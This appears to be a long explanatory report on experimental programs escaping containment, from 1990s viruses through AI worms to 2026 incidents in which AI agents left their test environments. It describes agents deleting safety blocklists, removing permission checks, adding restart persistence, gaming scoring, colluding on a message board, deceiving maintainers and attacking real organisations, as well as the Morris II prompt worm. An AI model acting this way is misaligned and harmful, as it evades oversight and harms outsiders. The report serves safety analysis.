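| PromptLock (2025) | yes | only as a file, with no infections | its authors uploaded it to a malware-scanning service |

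### Bliss

On 29 September 1996 somebody posted Bliss, a Linux virus, to three online discussion groups under the subject "oops, I leaked an alpha copy of Bliss". Wu (1997, *Re: Linux virus*) found the message in an archive of the groups the following February, after people had begun to report infections. The sender had forged the address and written in the message's identification line that nobody was to know who had leaked the program so early.

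The word "leaked" is weak evidence of an escape, because the message had a copy of the program attached, and someone who regretted losing control of it would hardly have distributed it further. The sender may have been the author making a joke, or somebody who had received an unfinished version.

When a user ran an infected program, Bliss searched the directories where the system looks for commands and attached itself to program files there. Hartman (1997), in *Linux Bliss virus*, warned colleagues at MIT that Bliss also tried to run commands on other machines through the remote shell, using the host's list of trusted machines. Morris's worm had used the same service and kind of list more than eight years earlier.

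Several features suggest that Bliss was an experiment. It displayed messages about the directories it was searching, which a virus meant to stay hidden would not do. It also had a command for removing itself from infected files, which VanRavenswaay (1997), in a separate *Re: Linux virus* message, spelled both "uninfect-files-please" and "disinfect-files-please". Huger (1997), in *In regards to the Linux 'Bliss' Virus*, thought Bliss looked "more like a research project than a malicious virus", but added that "it is out there" and wrote a tool for finding infected files.

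Bliss's removal command cleaned one machine at a time, and only if the user knew about both the virus and the command. Instructions for removing Bliss had appeared in the discussion groups in the autumn of 1996, yet people were still catching it the following February. One of them noticed it when a previously working image editor began to print messages about directories. The editor's distributors had received no other complaints, so the user could not tell where the infection came from.

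F-Secure, a Finnish security company, lists Bliss as the second known Linux virus. Neither F-Secure nor the people who wrote about Bliss in 1997 said how many machines it infected, named its author or reported a stated purpose. Bliss therefore meets the second condition but not the first, and it is not evidence of what a researcher assumed about containment.

### Cabir

Much more is known about Cabir's origin. *Viruses move to mobile phones*, published by the Russian security company Kaspersky on 15 June 2004, attributed the worm to a writer using the name Vallez, a member of 29A, an international group that specialised in viruses meant to prove that something was possible. Cabir was the first worm written for smartphones. It ran on Symbian, the operating system of many Nokia phones, and sent a copy of itself, disguised as a security tool, to the first phone it found within Bluetooth range.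 Kaspersky found no code meant to do damage and knew of no incidents.

Hypponen (2007), F-Secure's research chief, writes in *Status of cell phone malware in 2007* that a cell phone worm was created for "bragging rights" and that its creator posted it on a web site instead of releasing it. Within weeks somebody had downloaded it and released it in Southeast Asia. It soon spread worldwide, and people were still finding it three years later.

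The author therefore contained the worm by not starting it. This keeps a program off other people's machines only as long as everyone who gets a copy also chooses not to run it, and anyone can get a copy from a public web site. 29A also had a precedent to learn from in its own earlier demonstrations, which, according to Kaspersky, included Cap, the first virus of its type to cause a global epidemic.

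Bluetooth's range of about ten metres limited Cabir's spread, as did the need for the receiving phone's owner to accept the file and ignore a warning. But people carried infected phones with them when they travelled, and Hypponen found that the warning gave less protection than it seemed to. Victims told him that they had first answered no, but the question reappeared before they could reach the menu to switch Bluetooth off. The only way to escape it was to walk out of range, which few realised.

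It is unclear whether Vallez planned for any of this. *Original Cabir source code released too* (Mikko, 2005), a post on F-Secure's site, quotes comments in the worm's source code that name trains and restaurants as places where it would spread. Vallez had thought about how the worm would behave among the public, but that is not evidence of a plan to release it.

Publishing Cabir's source code made matters worse. On 28 December, *Source Code for Cabir Cell Phone Worm Released* (Naraine, 2004) reported that a member of a virus-writing group had posted the code online, and that only a limited number of people had it before then. F-Secure reported the release of the original code a week later, so there may have been two releases. By then other people had already begun to adapt Cabir. *Phone worm code goes public* (Keizer, 2004) reported that Cabir had carried other malicious programs to phones,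 including one called Skulls.

F-Secure also had to contain the worm while studying it. An analyst can unplug an infected computer from its network, but an infected phone may start transmitting as soon as someone switches it on, and in 2004 the company had no room that blocked radio signals. Its staff took four infected phones to the bomb shelter in the basement of their office building and posted a guard at the door before turning them on. F-Secure later built laboratories lined with aluminium and copper.

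### Samy and ikee

Two well-known worms from the following years spread widely but were not research. Samy Kamkar wrote one of them in 2005 to collect friends on MySpace, then a leading social network. Anyone who viewed an infected profile while logged in added him as a friend without knowing it, and the code copied itself into that person's profile. Like Morris, Kamkar released his program on purpose and misjudged how fast it would spread. He expected it to spread slowly, but it reached more than a million profiles in about a day. MySpace had to take its site offline to remove the worm, and Kamkar later pleaded guilty to a felony in California.

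Ashley Towns, a young Australian, released the ikee worm in November 2009. It infected only iPhones whose owners had removed Apple's restrictions, installed a remote-login service and kept its default password. It changed the phone's background to a picture of the singer Rick Astley. Towns said he had been curious and that owners should have changed the password, so the worm was partly a demonstration, but he deliberately released it onto strangers' phones. As with Cabir, others soon adapted the idea, and within weeks a malicious version was attacking customers of a Dutch bank.

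### PromptLock

In August 2025 the security company ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which it named PromptLock. Ransomware typically encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to restore them. The program turned out to be a research prototype from New York University.

In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a large language model could run a whole ransomware attack with no human operator. Their prototype contained written instructions instead of finished attack code. It sent these to a model, which wrote new code for each machine, chose what to do with the files it found and composed the ransom note. One of the team told the student newspaper Washington Square News (2025) that they wanted to alert the security community. The team began in late July and finished its evaluation by the end of August.

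The precautions for running the prototype seem to have been sound. Raz and colleagues tested it in an isolated environment whose only outside connection was to the model. They also gave it no way to spread between machines, so a copy run by mistake would have stayed on one computer.

But the file itself left the laboratory. Raz said in CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’* that the team uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal during final testing. VirusTotal checks files for malware, and security companies search it for new threats. According to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*, the upload did not clearly show its academic origin. ESET knew only that it had come from a user in the United States.

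ESET (2025) lists seven samples of the ransomware, some for Windows and some for Linux. ESET said from the start that it had not seen the ransomware used in actual attacks and that the program was probably a demonstration or unfinished work. According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, the program's origin was discovered two days after ESET's announcement. In an update dated 3 September, ESET stood by its finding that the samples were the first known AI-powered ransomware.

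PromptLock does not meet the second condition, because nobody reported an infected machine. It was not an escape either, since the researchers uploaded the file themselves. They did not label it, and a label would probably have prevented ESET's confusion. The case also shows that containing a program while it runs is different from controlling who has a copy of it. Raz and colleagues write that "no usable ransomware samples were released", but at least one outside company had obtained the files, so the statement can be true only if the samples were not usable. iTnews reports that the prototype did not work outside the laboratory, and it could have done nothing without a model to write its code. However, ESET found that the samples used a freely available model, which other people could have set up themselves.

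Raz called the upload "a stroke of luck" because it had started a public discussion of defences and shown that the major antivirus products did not detect the program. The commission that judged Morris had called a similar benefit of his worm accidental, but no one had to clean up a machine after Raz's upload.

### A repair worm and a weapon

Welchia was not written as research, but it shows how little good intentions or careful limits do to control where a program goes. It appeared in August 2003, about a week after another worm, Blaster, had begun infecting Windows computers. Welchia got in through the same security hole, deleted Blaster, downloaded Microsoft's repair and restarted the machine. Its unknown author had given it an end date, so that a copy would delete itself if it started up in 2004 or later. But like Morris's worm, Welchia did most of its harm by overloading systems. It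 looked for new targets by sending out enormous numbers of short test messages, and the traffic clogged large networks, including that of the US Navy and Marine Corps.

Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, was built to damage equipment at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged it. Its makers built in more limits than Morris had. A copy on a USB drive stopped spreading after infecting three machines, the worm was due to stop spreading in June 2012, and the destructive part ran only if it found industrial equipment arranged in a particular way. The worm still spread beyond Natanz. By the end of September 2010, the security company Symantec had counted roughly 100,000 infected computers, about 60 percent of them in Iran. The limits do seem to have kept it from doing physical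 damage elsewhere.

### Morris II

Researchers have also built worms that use AI and reported no escape. In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi created one named Morris II, after the 1988 worm. It targeted AI assistants that read people's email and draft replies. The worm was a piece of text, called a prompt, that made an assistant copy the text into the messages it sent, so that the assistants receiving those messages did the same. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, who built the University of Toronto's worm, count Morris II as a forerunner in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They point out, however, that the AI model in Morris II was mainly the target of the attack or the medium through which the worm spread, whereas in their worm the model carried out the attack.

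Cohen, Bitton and Nassi tested the worm on assistants in their own set-up instead of on a public email service. Such a worm needs assistants that act on incoming mail and send messages without a person checking them. The researchers decided which assistants were connected, and so where the worm's text could go.

### The Toronto worm

The Toronto experiment, published as a preprint in June 2026, was a harder test of containment because the worm broke into computers on its own. Morris's program had a fixed set of ways in, so a host that had closed them all was safe. The Toronto worm was an AI agent that searched each host for a weakness and wrote an attack to exploit it. It then gained administrator access, copied itself to the host and started the copy. It ran on a freely downloadable model small enough for a single powerful graphics processor, so no AI company could have stopped it by closing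 an account.

Guan and colleagues released one agent at a time into a network of 33 virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on real ones. The network included Linux and Windows systems and small devices such as a printer and a camera. The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, with nobody steering the worm. The results below are averages per run.

| Stage | Average per run | Share of the 33 hosts |
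|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified a vulnerability | 31.3 | 95% |
| Gained administrator's powers | 23.1 hosts | 70% |
| Started a new copy | 20.4 hosts | 62% |

Guan and colleagues say that the worm exploited 73.8 percent of the network, but their averages give 23.1 of 33 hosts, or 70 percent. The published figure is probably the share of identified vulnerabilities that the worm exploited, because 23.1 is 73.8 percent of the 31.3 it identified. The figure of 61.8 percent for hosts running a new copy is consistent with a network of 33 hosts.

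About one in three of the Toronto worm's attacks succeeded from start to finish. Of 954 attempts in the 15 runs, the worm found the right weakness in 785, gained full control in 346 and started a new copy in 306. It spread despite the failures because different copies kept retrying the hosts that had resisted, each time with a fresh line of reasoning. It needed hundreds of requests to its model for each host and took about five days to reach half the network, while Morris's worm had crossed the United States in hours.

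The figures are weak evidence of how far such a worm would get in a real company. The researchers had planted at least one weakness in every host, installed no intrusion detection software and allowed every host to contact every other. In the main runs, the copies also used a shared pool of graphics processors outside the test network, so they did not have to set up the model on the machines they captured. The researchers tested that step separately, giving the agent the administrator's password in advance, and the agent succeeded in 22 of 32 attempts.

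### How the Toronto team contained it

The worm was designed to gain full control of the machines it reached, which would include any safeguards on them, such as a firewall or an off switch. Guan and colleagues therefore put four layers of barriers outside the virtual machines, in the hypervisor (the software that runs them) and the servers around it.

1. A filter in the hypervisor's host system blocked all traffic leaving the virtual machines except for a few permitted kinds.
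2. Web requests went to a server that returned only files the researchers had stored beforehand. The worm could download software as if it were online, but it never reached the Internet.
3. Before each launch, the researchers blocked the laboratory's own servers from opening outside connections. This closed indirect routes, such as a request that a server might have passed on for the worm.
4. Each copy needed permission to start from a service outside the virtual machines, which refused any request from outside the test network. It also refused if a continuous check found that one of the other barriers was missing.

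The fourth layer, a request for permission, guarded against a researcher starting the worm on an ordinary laptop by mistake. Guan and colleagues do not count it as a barrier against the worm, because anyone who can change the program can remove the request. The other layers partly depended on one another. The filter had to let web requests through to the storage server, so it could not have contained the worm alone for this kind of traffic. A monitoring program checked every minute that web requests were still going to the right place and restored the setting if they were not.

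The agents interfered with the safeguards they could reach. The worm's code included a list of addresses it was not allowed to attack, and some agents found this list and deleted the address they wanted, but the filter outside the virtual machines still applied. A fault in the code that requested permission to start also wrongly stopped new copies on two kinds of host. Several times, the agent that had made the copy read the error message, removed the check from the copy's code and tried again successfully. Nobody had instructed the agents to delete addresses or remove the check. In two other runs, an agent arranged for a copy to restart if somebody stopped it, which was not part of the experiment.

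In one run, the researchers accidentally packed a file of passwords for managing the test machines into the worm's code. An agent found the file and shared the passwords with the other copies, and the worm spread rapidly. After 80 hours, the researchers stopped the copies by hand but missed one. It still had the passwords, and the worm spread through the test network a second time. The researchers left this run out of their averages. A single surviving copy could restart the spread, as John Walker had warned about ANIMAL in the 1970s. Shutting down all the virtual machines from outside would presumably have stopped the worm at once.

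Guan and colleagues never observed the worm leaving the test network, but when they reviewed the set-up afterwards, they found one flaw in the rules that had applied during the experiments. A copy with full control of its machine could have disguised the source of its messages and sent them to a few services on the computer running the hypervisor. The researchers rated the risk as low because the copy could not have received replies and the services did little more than tell the time and look up addresses. Any other escape would have required an unknown flaw in the hypervisor or in the hardware that isolates the graphics processors.

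This is strong evidence that the protocol worked against this worm, but weaker evidence about more capable agents, because the model was small and often made mistakes when writing code. The finding comes from the people who built the worm and its containment, in a paper still under peer review. They recommend that other experts review the containment of such experiments separately from the results. They also consulted the university and Canadian government bodies before publishing, withheld technical details, and plan to give the worm's code only to researchers the university has vetted.

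### Why these cases cannot give an escape rate

A count of these cases cannot show how often research programs escape, because both escapes and successful containment go unreported. Security companies routinely run malicious programs in isolated laboratories, and hardly anyone reports the tests in which nothing gets out. F-Secure's session in the bomb shelter is an exception, mainly because it makes a good story.

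Escapes also go unnoticed if they cause no trouble. People found Morris's worm because it overloaded machines, and one user found Bliss because it printed messages. A virus that copied itself a few times on other people's computers and then stopped would leave little evidence, and anyone who found it might not recognise it as research. ESET, for example, could not tell where PromptLock had come from until the researchers got in touch.

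The effect of this selection depends on how likely each outcome is to become public:

reported odds of an escape = true odds × (chance that an escape becomes public ÷ chance that a contained experiment becomes public)

Suppose, for illustration, that 10 out of 1,000 experiments escape, and that half of the escapes and 1 percent of the contained experiments become public. The public record would then hold 5 escapes and about 10 contained experiments, and a reader would conclude that a third of such programs escape, when the true rate is 1 percent. If only one escape in 200 became public, the record would instead make escapes look about half as common as they are. Nobody knows how often either kind of experiment becomes public, so the record could overstate or understate the escape rate.

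Near misses are even harder to count, since only the researchers know about them. The missed copy and the deleted safety checks in Toronto are public because Guan and colleagues described them in an appendix. They could have reported the same averages without mentioning either.

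## What happened when AI agents left their test environments in 2026?

The Toronto worm stayed inside its test network, but agents from several other tests in 2026 did not. In July, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandbox and spent about two and a half days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic, a rival developer, then searched its records and found that its models had broken into three organisations since April. Also in July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) caught agents in one of its tests attacking outsiders.

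The agents got out in a different way each time. OpenAI's agents broke through the barrier around their test environment, Anthropic's had an internet connection that the testers did not know about, and AISI had left the connection open on purpose. Most of the evidence comes from the organisations that ran the tests. The attack on Hugging Face is better documented, because Hugging Face published its own reconstruction and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the agents' records.

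### The test at OpenAI

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. Each one gives the agent a program with a known vulnerability and requires it to write an attack that exploits it. The agent proves success by retrieving a hidden string, called a flag. The instructions allowed agents to exploit only the named vulnerability and warned that any other method would count as a failure. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products, to measure the most its models could do.

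Many of the exercises were unintentionally impossible, because it is often hard to tell whether an attacker can really use a given vulnerability. In its technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises. The benchmark's makers put the impossible share higher, at 30 to 40 percent, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

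Each agent worked in its own container, a closed-off part of a computer, with no direct internet connection. Agents still had to install software, so OpenAI gave them an internal store of software packages, a product called Artifactory. They all used the same store, most with the same login. OpenAI assumed that agents could not reach the internet or each other, but the shared store gave them a route to both.

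### Two months of warnings

The first signs came in training runs two months before the attack. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet that it could not open. It tried and failed to reach them through the package store, but left a file behind. On 12 May an agent with a similar problem deliberately left a note there: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes the next day and added their own.

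| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | reached the internet through the package store | an internal team saw messages between agents and forbidden internet use at about this time |
| 26 June | gained administrator's control of the store | traced a security alert to ExploitGym the next day, but on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4 July | overloaded the store until it failed | found the intrusion on 5 July, took the store offline and closed the holes it had found |
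| 7 July | | resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 8–9 July | got out again through a different flaw | did not notice |
| 11–13 July | attacked Hugging Face | did not notice |
| 19 July | took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | received an alert and investigated |
| 20 July | | connected its agents with the attack and stopped the test |

On 27 June, the people who answered the alert already knew that agents were using the store to exchange messages and move through the network. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognize what this meant. OpenAI's repairs on 5 and 6 July addressed a flaw in a JFrog product, which it reported to the company. The research model that had helped exploit the flaw went back to the same test.

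Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described this as a failure to act on several signs that models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI is the only source for what happened in May and June, because METR looked almost entirely at runs from 7 July onwards. OpenAI has little reason to invent warnings that it missed, though it could have left some out.

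### The message board

The new runs launched tens of thousands of agents. On the evening of 8 July, an agent assigned an impossible exercise started what became the main message board, and more than 50 others found it within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. METR estimates that 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

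The impossible exercises seem to have driven much of this. OpenAI found that 93 percent of the exercises the agents discussed on the board had never been solved, though such exercises made up only 22 percent of the total. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work on a problem.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any exercise, and they could apparently have submitted it and passed. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a second check on how each agent had obtained its flag. They spent the next few days trying to fool that check, although METR understands that OpenAI never ran one.

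The agents divided the work among themselves. One handed out hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while that agent was active. Some pressed agents that had nearly used up their working budgets to try experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own exercises but teach the others something.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents attacked Hugging Face to look for records of other ExploitGym runs. On 10 July one of them found working login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and posted the credentials on the board. On 11 July agents began running their own commands on the company's servers. In under 13 hours they went from access to one machine to administrator-level control over several groups of machines. About 700 agents took part. METR separately examined 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours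 before the attack began, and found that over 90 percent joined in.

OpenAI and METR disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that they wanted to cheat by finding solutions online, and Hugging Face's investigators also thought they were after reference solutions. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. METR's reading is more convincing, because many of the agents had the flags and were already confident that their exercise had no solution. Neither OpenAI nor METR suggests that any agent wanted to harm Hugging Face.

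METR, which could read the text in which the models reason before they act, found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignment. They joined anyway because they expected the results to be useful to the other agents. Early reports had made the agents look more innocent. In late July, Fortune (2026) wrote that the models might not have considered their work cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee, Adrien Carreira, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

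OpenAI reports that its agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts and internal messaging service. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 agent actions between 9 and 13 July and said the agents had opened no customer content except five datasets that looked related to the tests. The agents also stored files in a stranger's account on another service and broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal.

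OpenAI had no part in ending the attack. A large share of the agents' runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and activity fell sharply. Hugging Face cut off the remaining access on 13 July.

### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported an attack by "an autonomous AI agent" to law enforcement without knowing whose agent it was. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

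On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in part of its own research systems, which agents had taken control of. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and on 20 July they warned Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in at its own systems, and its investigation had turned up the name of OpenAI's package store. The warning came nine days after the attack began and 55 days after an OpenAI team first saw agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

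On 20 July staff stopped the test and removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down every run of the research model and related models, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version.

OpenAI also corrected its public account as it learned more. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists several of the changes. OpenAI added that agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services and that its forthcoming model, Astra, was not involved. According to the technical report, a model from the same family as Astra, but with different later training, took part in the intrusion into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July.

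### How far the evidence can be trusted

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could not question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. OpenAI chose which dates they could examine, supplied the records and had the right to remove confidential material. The investigators write that OpenAI did not remove anything important to their conclusions without saying so.

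The investigators' figures for agents and messages are fairly solid because they come from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 records of individual runs. Their conclusions about the agents' reasoning are weaker. The records were too long for people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They noticed no lies from the model but were not confident that they would have caught one. At least 7 percent of the records also contained entries that agents had falsified while testing ways to fool the scoring.

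OpenAI is the only source for three of its reassurances. It says that the July activity did not affect its customers' data and that the filters in its public products would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe. It also says that, in preliminary experiments, the instructions it gives to its coding product cut attempts to break into other systems to less than 1 percent of their earlier rate. METR did not examine any of these claims.

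### Anthropic's three break-ins

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a search that began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs. In six of those runs, AI agents had broken into a total of three real organisations.

The models were supposed to find a flag inside a fictional company's network, which a contractor named Irregular had built. Anthropic told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, but set no limits on where they could look. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the machines were connected to the internet, so no model had to break out to reach it.

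In the most serious case, the fictional company had the same name as a real one with a website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its simulated target, so it attacked the real company instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the system was real but continued.

In the second case, a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, expecting the fictional company's systems to install it. The model noted in its reasoning that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then decided that it must still be in a simulation, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026. The package was public for about an hour before PyPI's automatic defences removed it, and 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it.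 One of them belonged to a security company that checks new packages for malware, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into the company's systems.

In the third case, an unreleased research model could not find its target, scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the company was real and stopped. This was the only one of the three cases in which the model stopped for that reason.

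The earliest of these runs took place in April, about three months before Anthropic found them on 24 July. Anthropic had halted all its cybersecurity tests the day before, and it notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had noticed nothing.

Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is a model's tendency to act as its developers intend. Its best evidence is that the models had been falsely told they had no internet access. But that excuses Opus 4.7 only until it recognised that the systems belonged to a real company. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever it believed. The company also suggests that newer models may behave better, since only the newest one stopped, but concedes that three uncontrolled cases are weak evidence.

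This account comes entirely from Anthropic, although the company planned to give METR all the records for a review. According to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written summary, Anthropic temporarily halted some training, tightened its security and reorganised.

### The UK institute's test

AISI's *Incident Report* explains that AISI lets agents use the open internet and switches off the developers' filters to learn what a capable attacker could do with the model. Its case therefore did not involve a broken or mistaken barrier. The agents had to solve a challenge in a simulated network, and AISI expected them to use the internet for downloading tools. It ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the runs.

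In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and develop code. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier messages to look harmless. It also posted public instructions for other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

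Of the 19 actions, 17 came from Mythos 5 and two from GPT-5.6 Sol. Assuming that each run used one model, the actions occurred in about one in five of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and in one of the 35 Sol runs. These rates are unreliable because most of the actions were part of one agent's campaign, and some later agents built on it.

On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The activity had begun on 25 July. Staff looked at the agent's work within minutes of the alert and ended every run within an hour. Their monitoring was general, and nobody was watching the test as it ran. AISI found no real harm, but admits that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

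An impossible task is again part of the explanation. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed without going beyond the test. But agents also went beyond the test in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had assumed that models with safety training did not need to be told to leave outsiders alone, so it did not tell them.

AISI insists that this was not a sandbox escape, and the agents did not tamper with its own systems. It is closer to an overrun, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and they did more with it than AISI intended.

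### Irregular's other clients

Centers (2026), in *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies*, reported for the conservative outlet Blaze Media that Irregular's supposedly fake networks had been online in tests of models for OpenAI and Meta, as well as for Anthropic. This makes it less likely that the fault was a single misunderstanding with one client.

Meta's model, like Anthropic's, was therefore supposed to be in a closed network, and that boundary was misconfigured rather than broken. Centers criticises Irregular for not sharing how bad the problem was, and cites people who called its account of the damage "marketing spin". Anthropic's disclosure gives dates, numbers of runs and what each model took, so it is stronger evidence about Anthropic than his article is about Meta. OpenAI says its case at Irregular was separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

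### The run that OpenAI stopped in September

On 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run again left its sandbox, and it contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI had strengthened its defences since July, and the new monitoring partly worked. According to IBTimes UK's account of the complaint in a later lawsuit by California, OpenAI detected the agent within minutes. But nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two hours until human reviewers stepped in.

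OpenAI paused training of its latest models that week. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review interview with Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. It reports that the company would resume only when it was confident of its safeguards, and that it was reviewing records of agent activity back to January. Chen said that the known cases of agents breaking containment all belonged to one cluster in May and June, with the same few models and the same flawed test procedures, which OpenAI had since dropped. The September run does not fit that description, and the 11 July attack falls outside those dates, unless Chen meant only where the trouble began.

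The search through old records found more incidents. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reported on 25 September that agents had posted more than 50 images from ChatGPT users online. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI's Rogue AI Agents Leaked 53 ChatGPT Images* (2026) put the number at 53 and added that agents had accessed US government websites. The Australian government said OpenAI took 84 days to tell it about a breach of the national health-care system.

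### Two cases in October

Smaller organisations had similar accidents in the autumn. Trajectory Labs, a research company, wanted to see what agents do when a task has no solution. It asked them for the official answers to nonexistent problems in FrontierMath, the research organisation Epoch AI's mathematics test, and repeatedly told them never to give up. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian summary of English-language reports, says about 40 agents began probing Epoch AI's real website for passwords and private records on 20 October.

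Epoch AI noticed, and set up a decoy for the agents to query and a "hotline" for writing to its staff. In three hours it counted 36,411 requests to the decoy and 487 messages. Some agents posed as employees. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents recognised the copy and went back to the real site. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

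The other case came from a single security researcher. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026), a Hungarian report, describes how ARTEX, an AI hacking tool, left its test environment and got into WorkOS, an American technology company. It copied customers' names, contact details and parts of their conversations with sales and support staff. The first confirmed access was on 25 October. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of the system on 30 October, after the copying had ended.

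The researcher came forward, said it had been an accident and told WorkOS he had deleted the data. An independent investigator confirmed that his tool was responsible. Nobody has published how the tool got out, and there is only the researcher's word that it was an accident and that he deleted the data.

### How long it took to notice

| Test | Barrier | Who noticed | Time since the first outside activity | What ended it |
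|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July | broken through | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 12 days for OpenAI | runs ending, then Hugging Face cutting access |
| Anthropic, from April | misconfigured | Anthropic, searching old records | about three months for the earliest | PyPI's defences in one case, the model itself in another |
| AISI, July | open on purpose | AISI's security team | three days | AISI, within an hour |
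| OpenAI, September | broken through, by California's account | OpenAI's monitoring | minutes | staff, two hours later |
| Trajectory Labs, October | real website within reach | Epoch AI | unclear | unclear |
| ARTEX, October | unexplained | a WorkOS employee | five days | nothing, since the copying had finished |

The testers' own monitoring alerted them in only two of the six cases. One of these came in September, after OpenAI had begun monitoring all its training runs. Anthropic's six runs might never have been discovered if OpenAI had not disclosed its case, because neither of the victims Anthropic reached had noticed them.

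### The lawsuit and the unreported cases

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's unfair competition law. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI publicly reported losing control of its agents 27 times during testing but told investigators it had happened more than 80 times. No court has tested these claims, and losing control of an agent does not mean that the agent successfully attacked anyone.

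If the numbers are right, at most about a third of one company's incidents had become public after four months of press attention and a state investigation. This gives a rough estimate of the chance that an escape becomes known, which the older cases could not provide. The estimate cannot be applied to other developers, which may count incidents differently or have searched less thoroughly.

Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that OpenAI rejected the charge of systematic neglect. The company said that all large AI developers face these risks and that the suit singles out one of them. The incidents at Anthropic and AISI support the first claim, but they do not justify the decision on 27 June to let the test continue.

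In the same week, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations would examine its models and safeguards. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will see unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems. METR will study the largest of OpenAI's training runs that reward a model for completing tasks. According to Inc. Russia, Apollo may examine only the models and periods agreed in advance, and OpenAI can still withhold material for security or intellectual property reasons.

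## What do these cases teach about assuming that experimental code stays contained?

Security specialists were comparing the attack on Hugging Face with the Morris worm within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. Schneier (2026), a well-known writer on computer security, asked on 3 August in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* why nobody was charging OpenAI under the law used to convict Morris. "That was also an experiment that escaped the lab," he wrote of the worm. He was using "escaped" loosely, since Morris released the worm himself.

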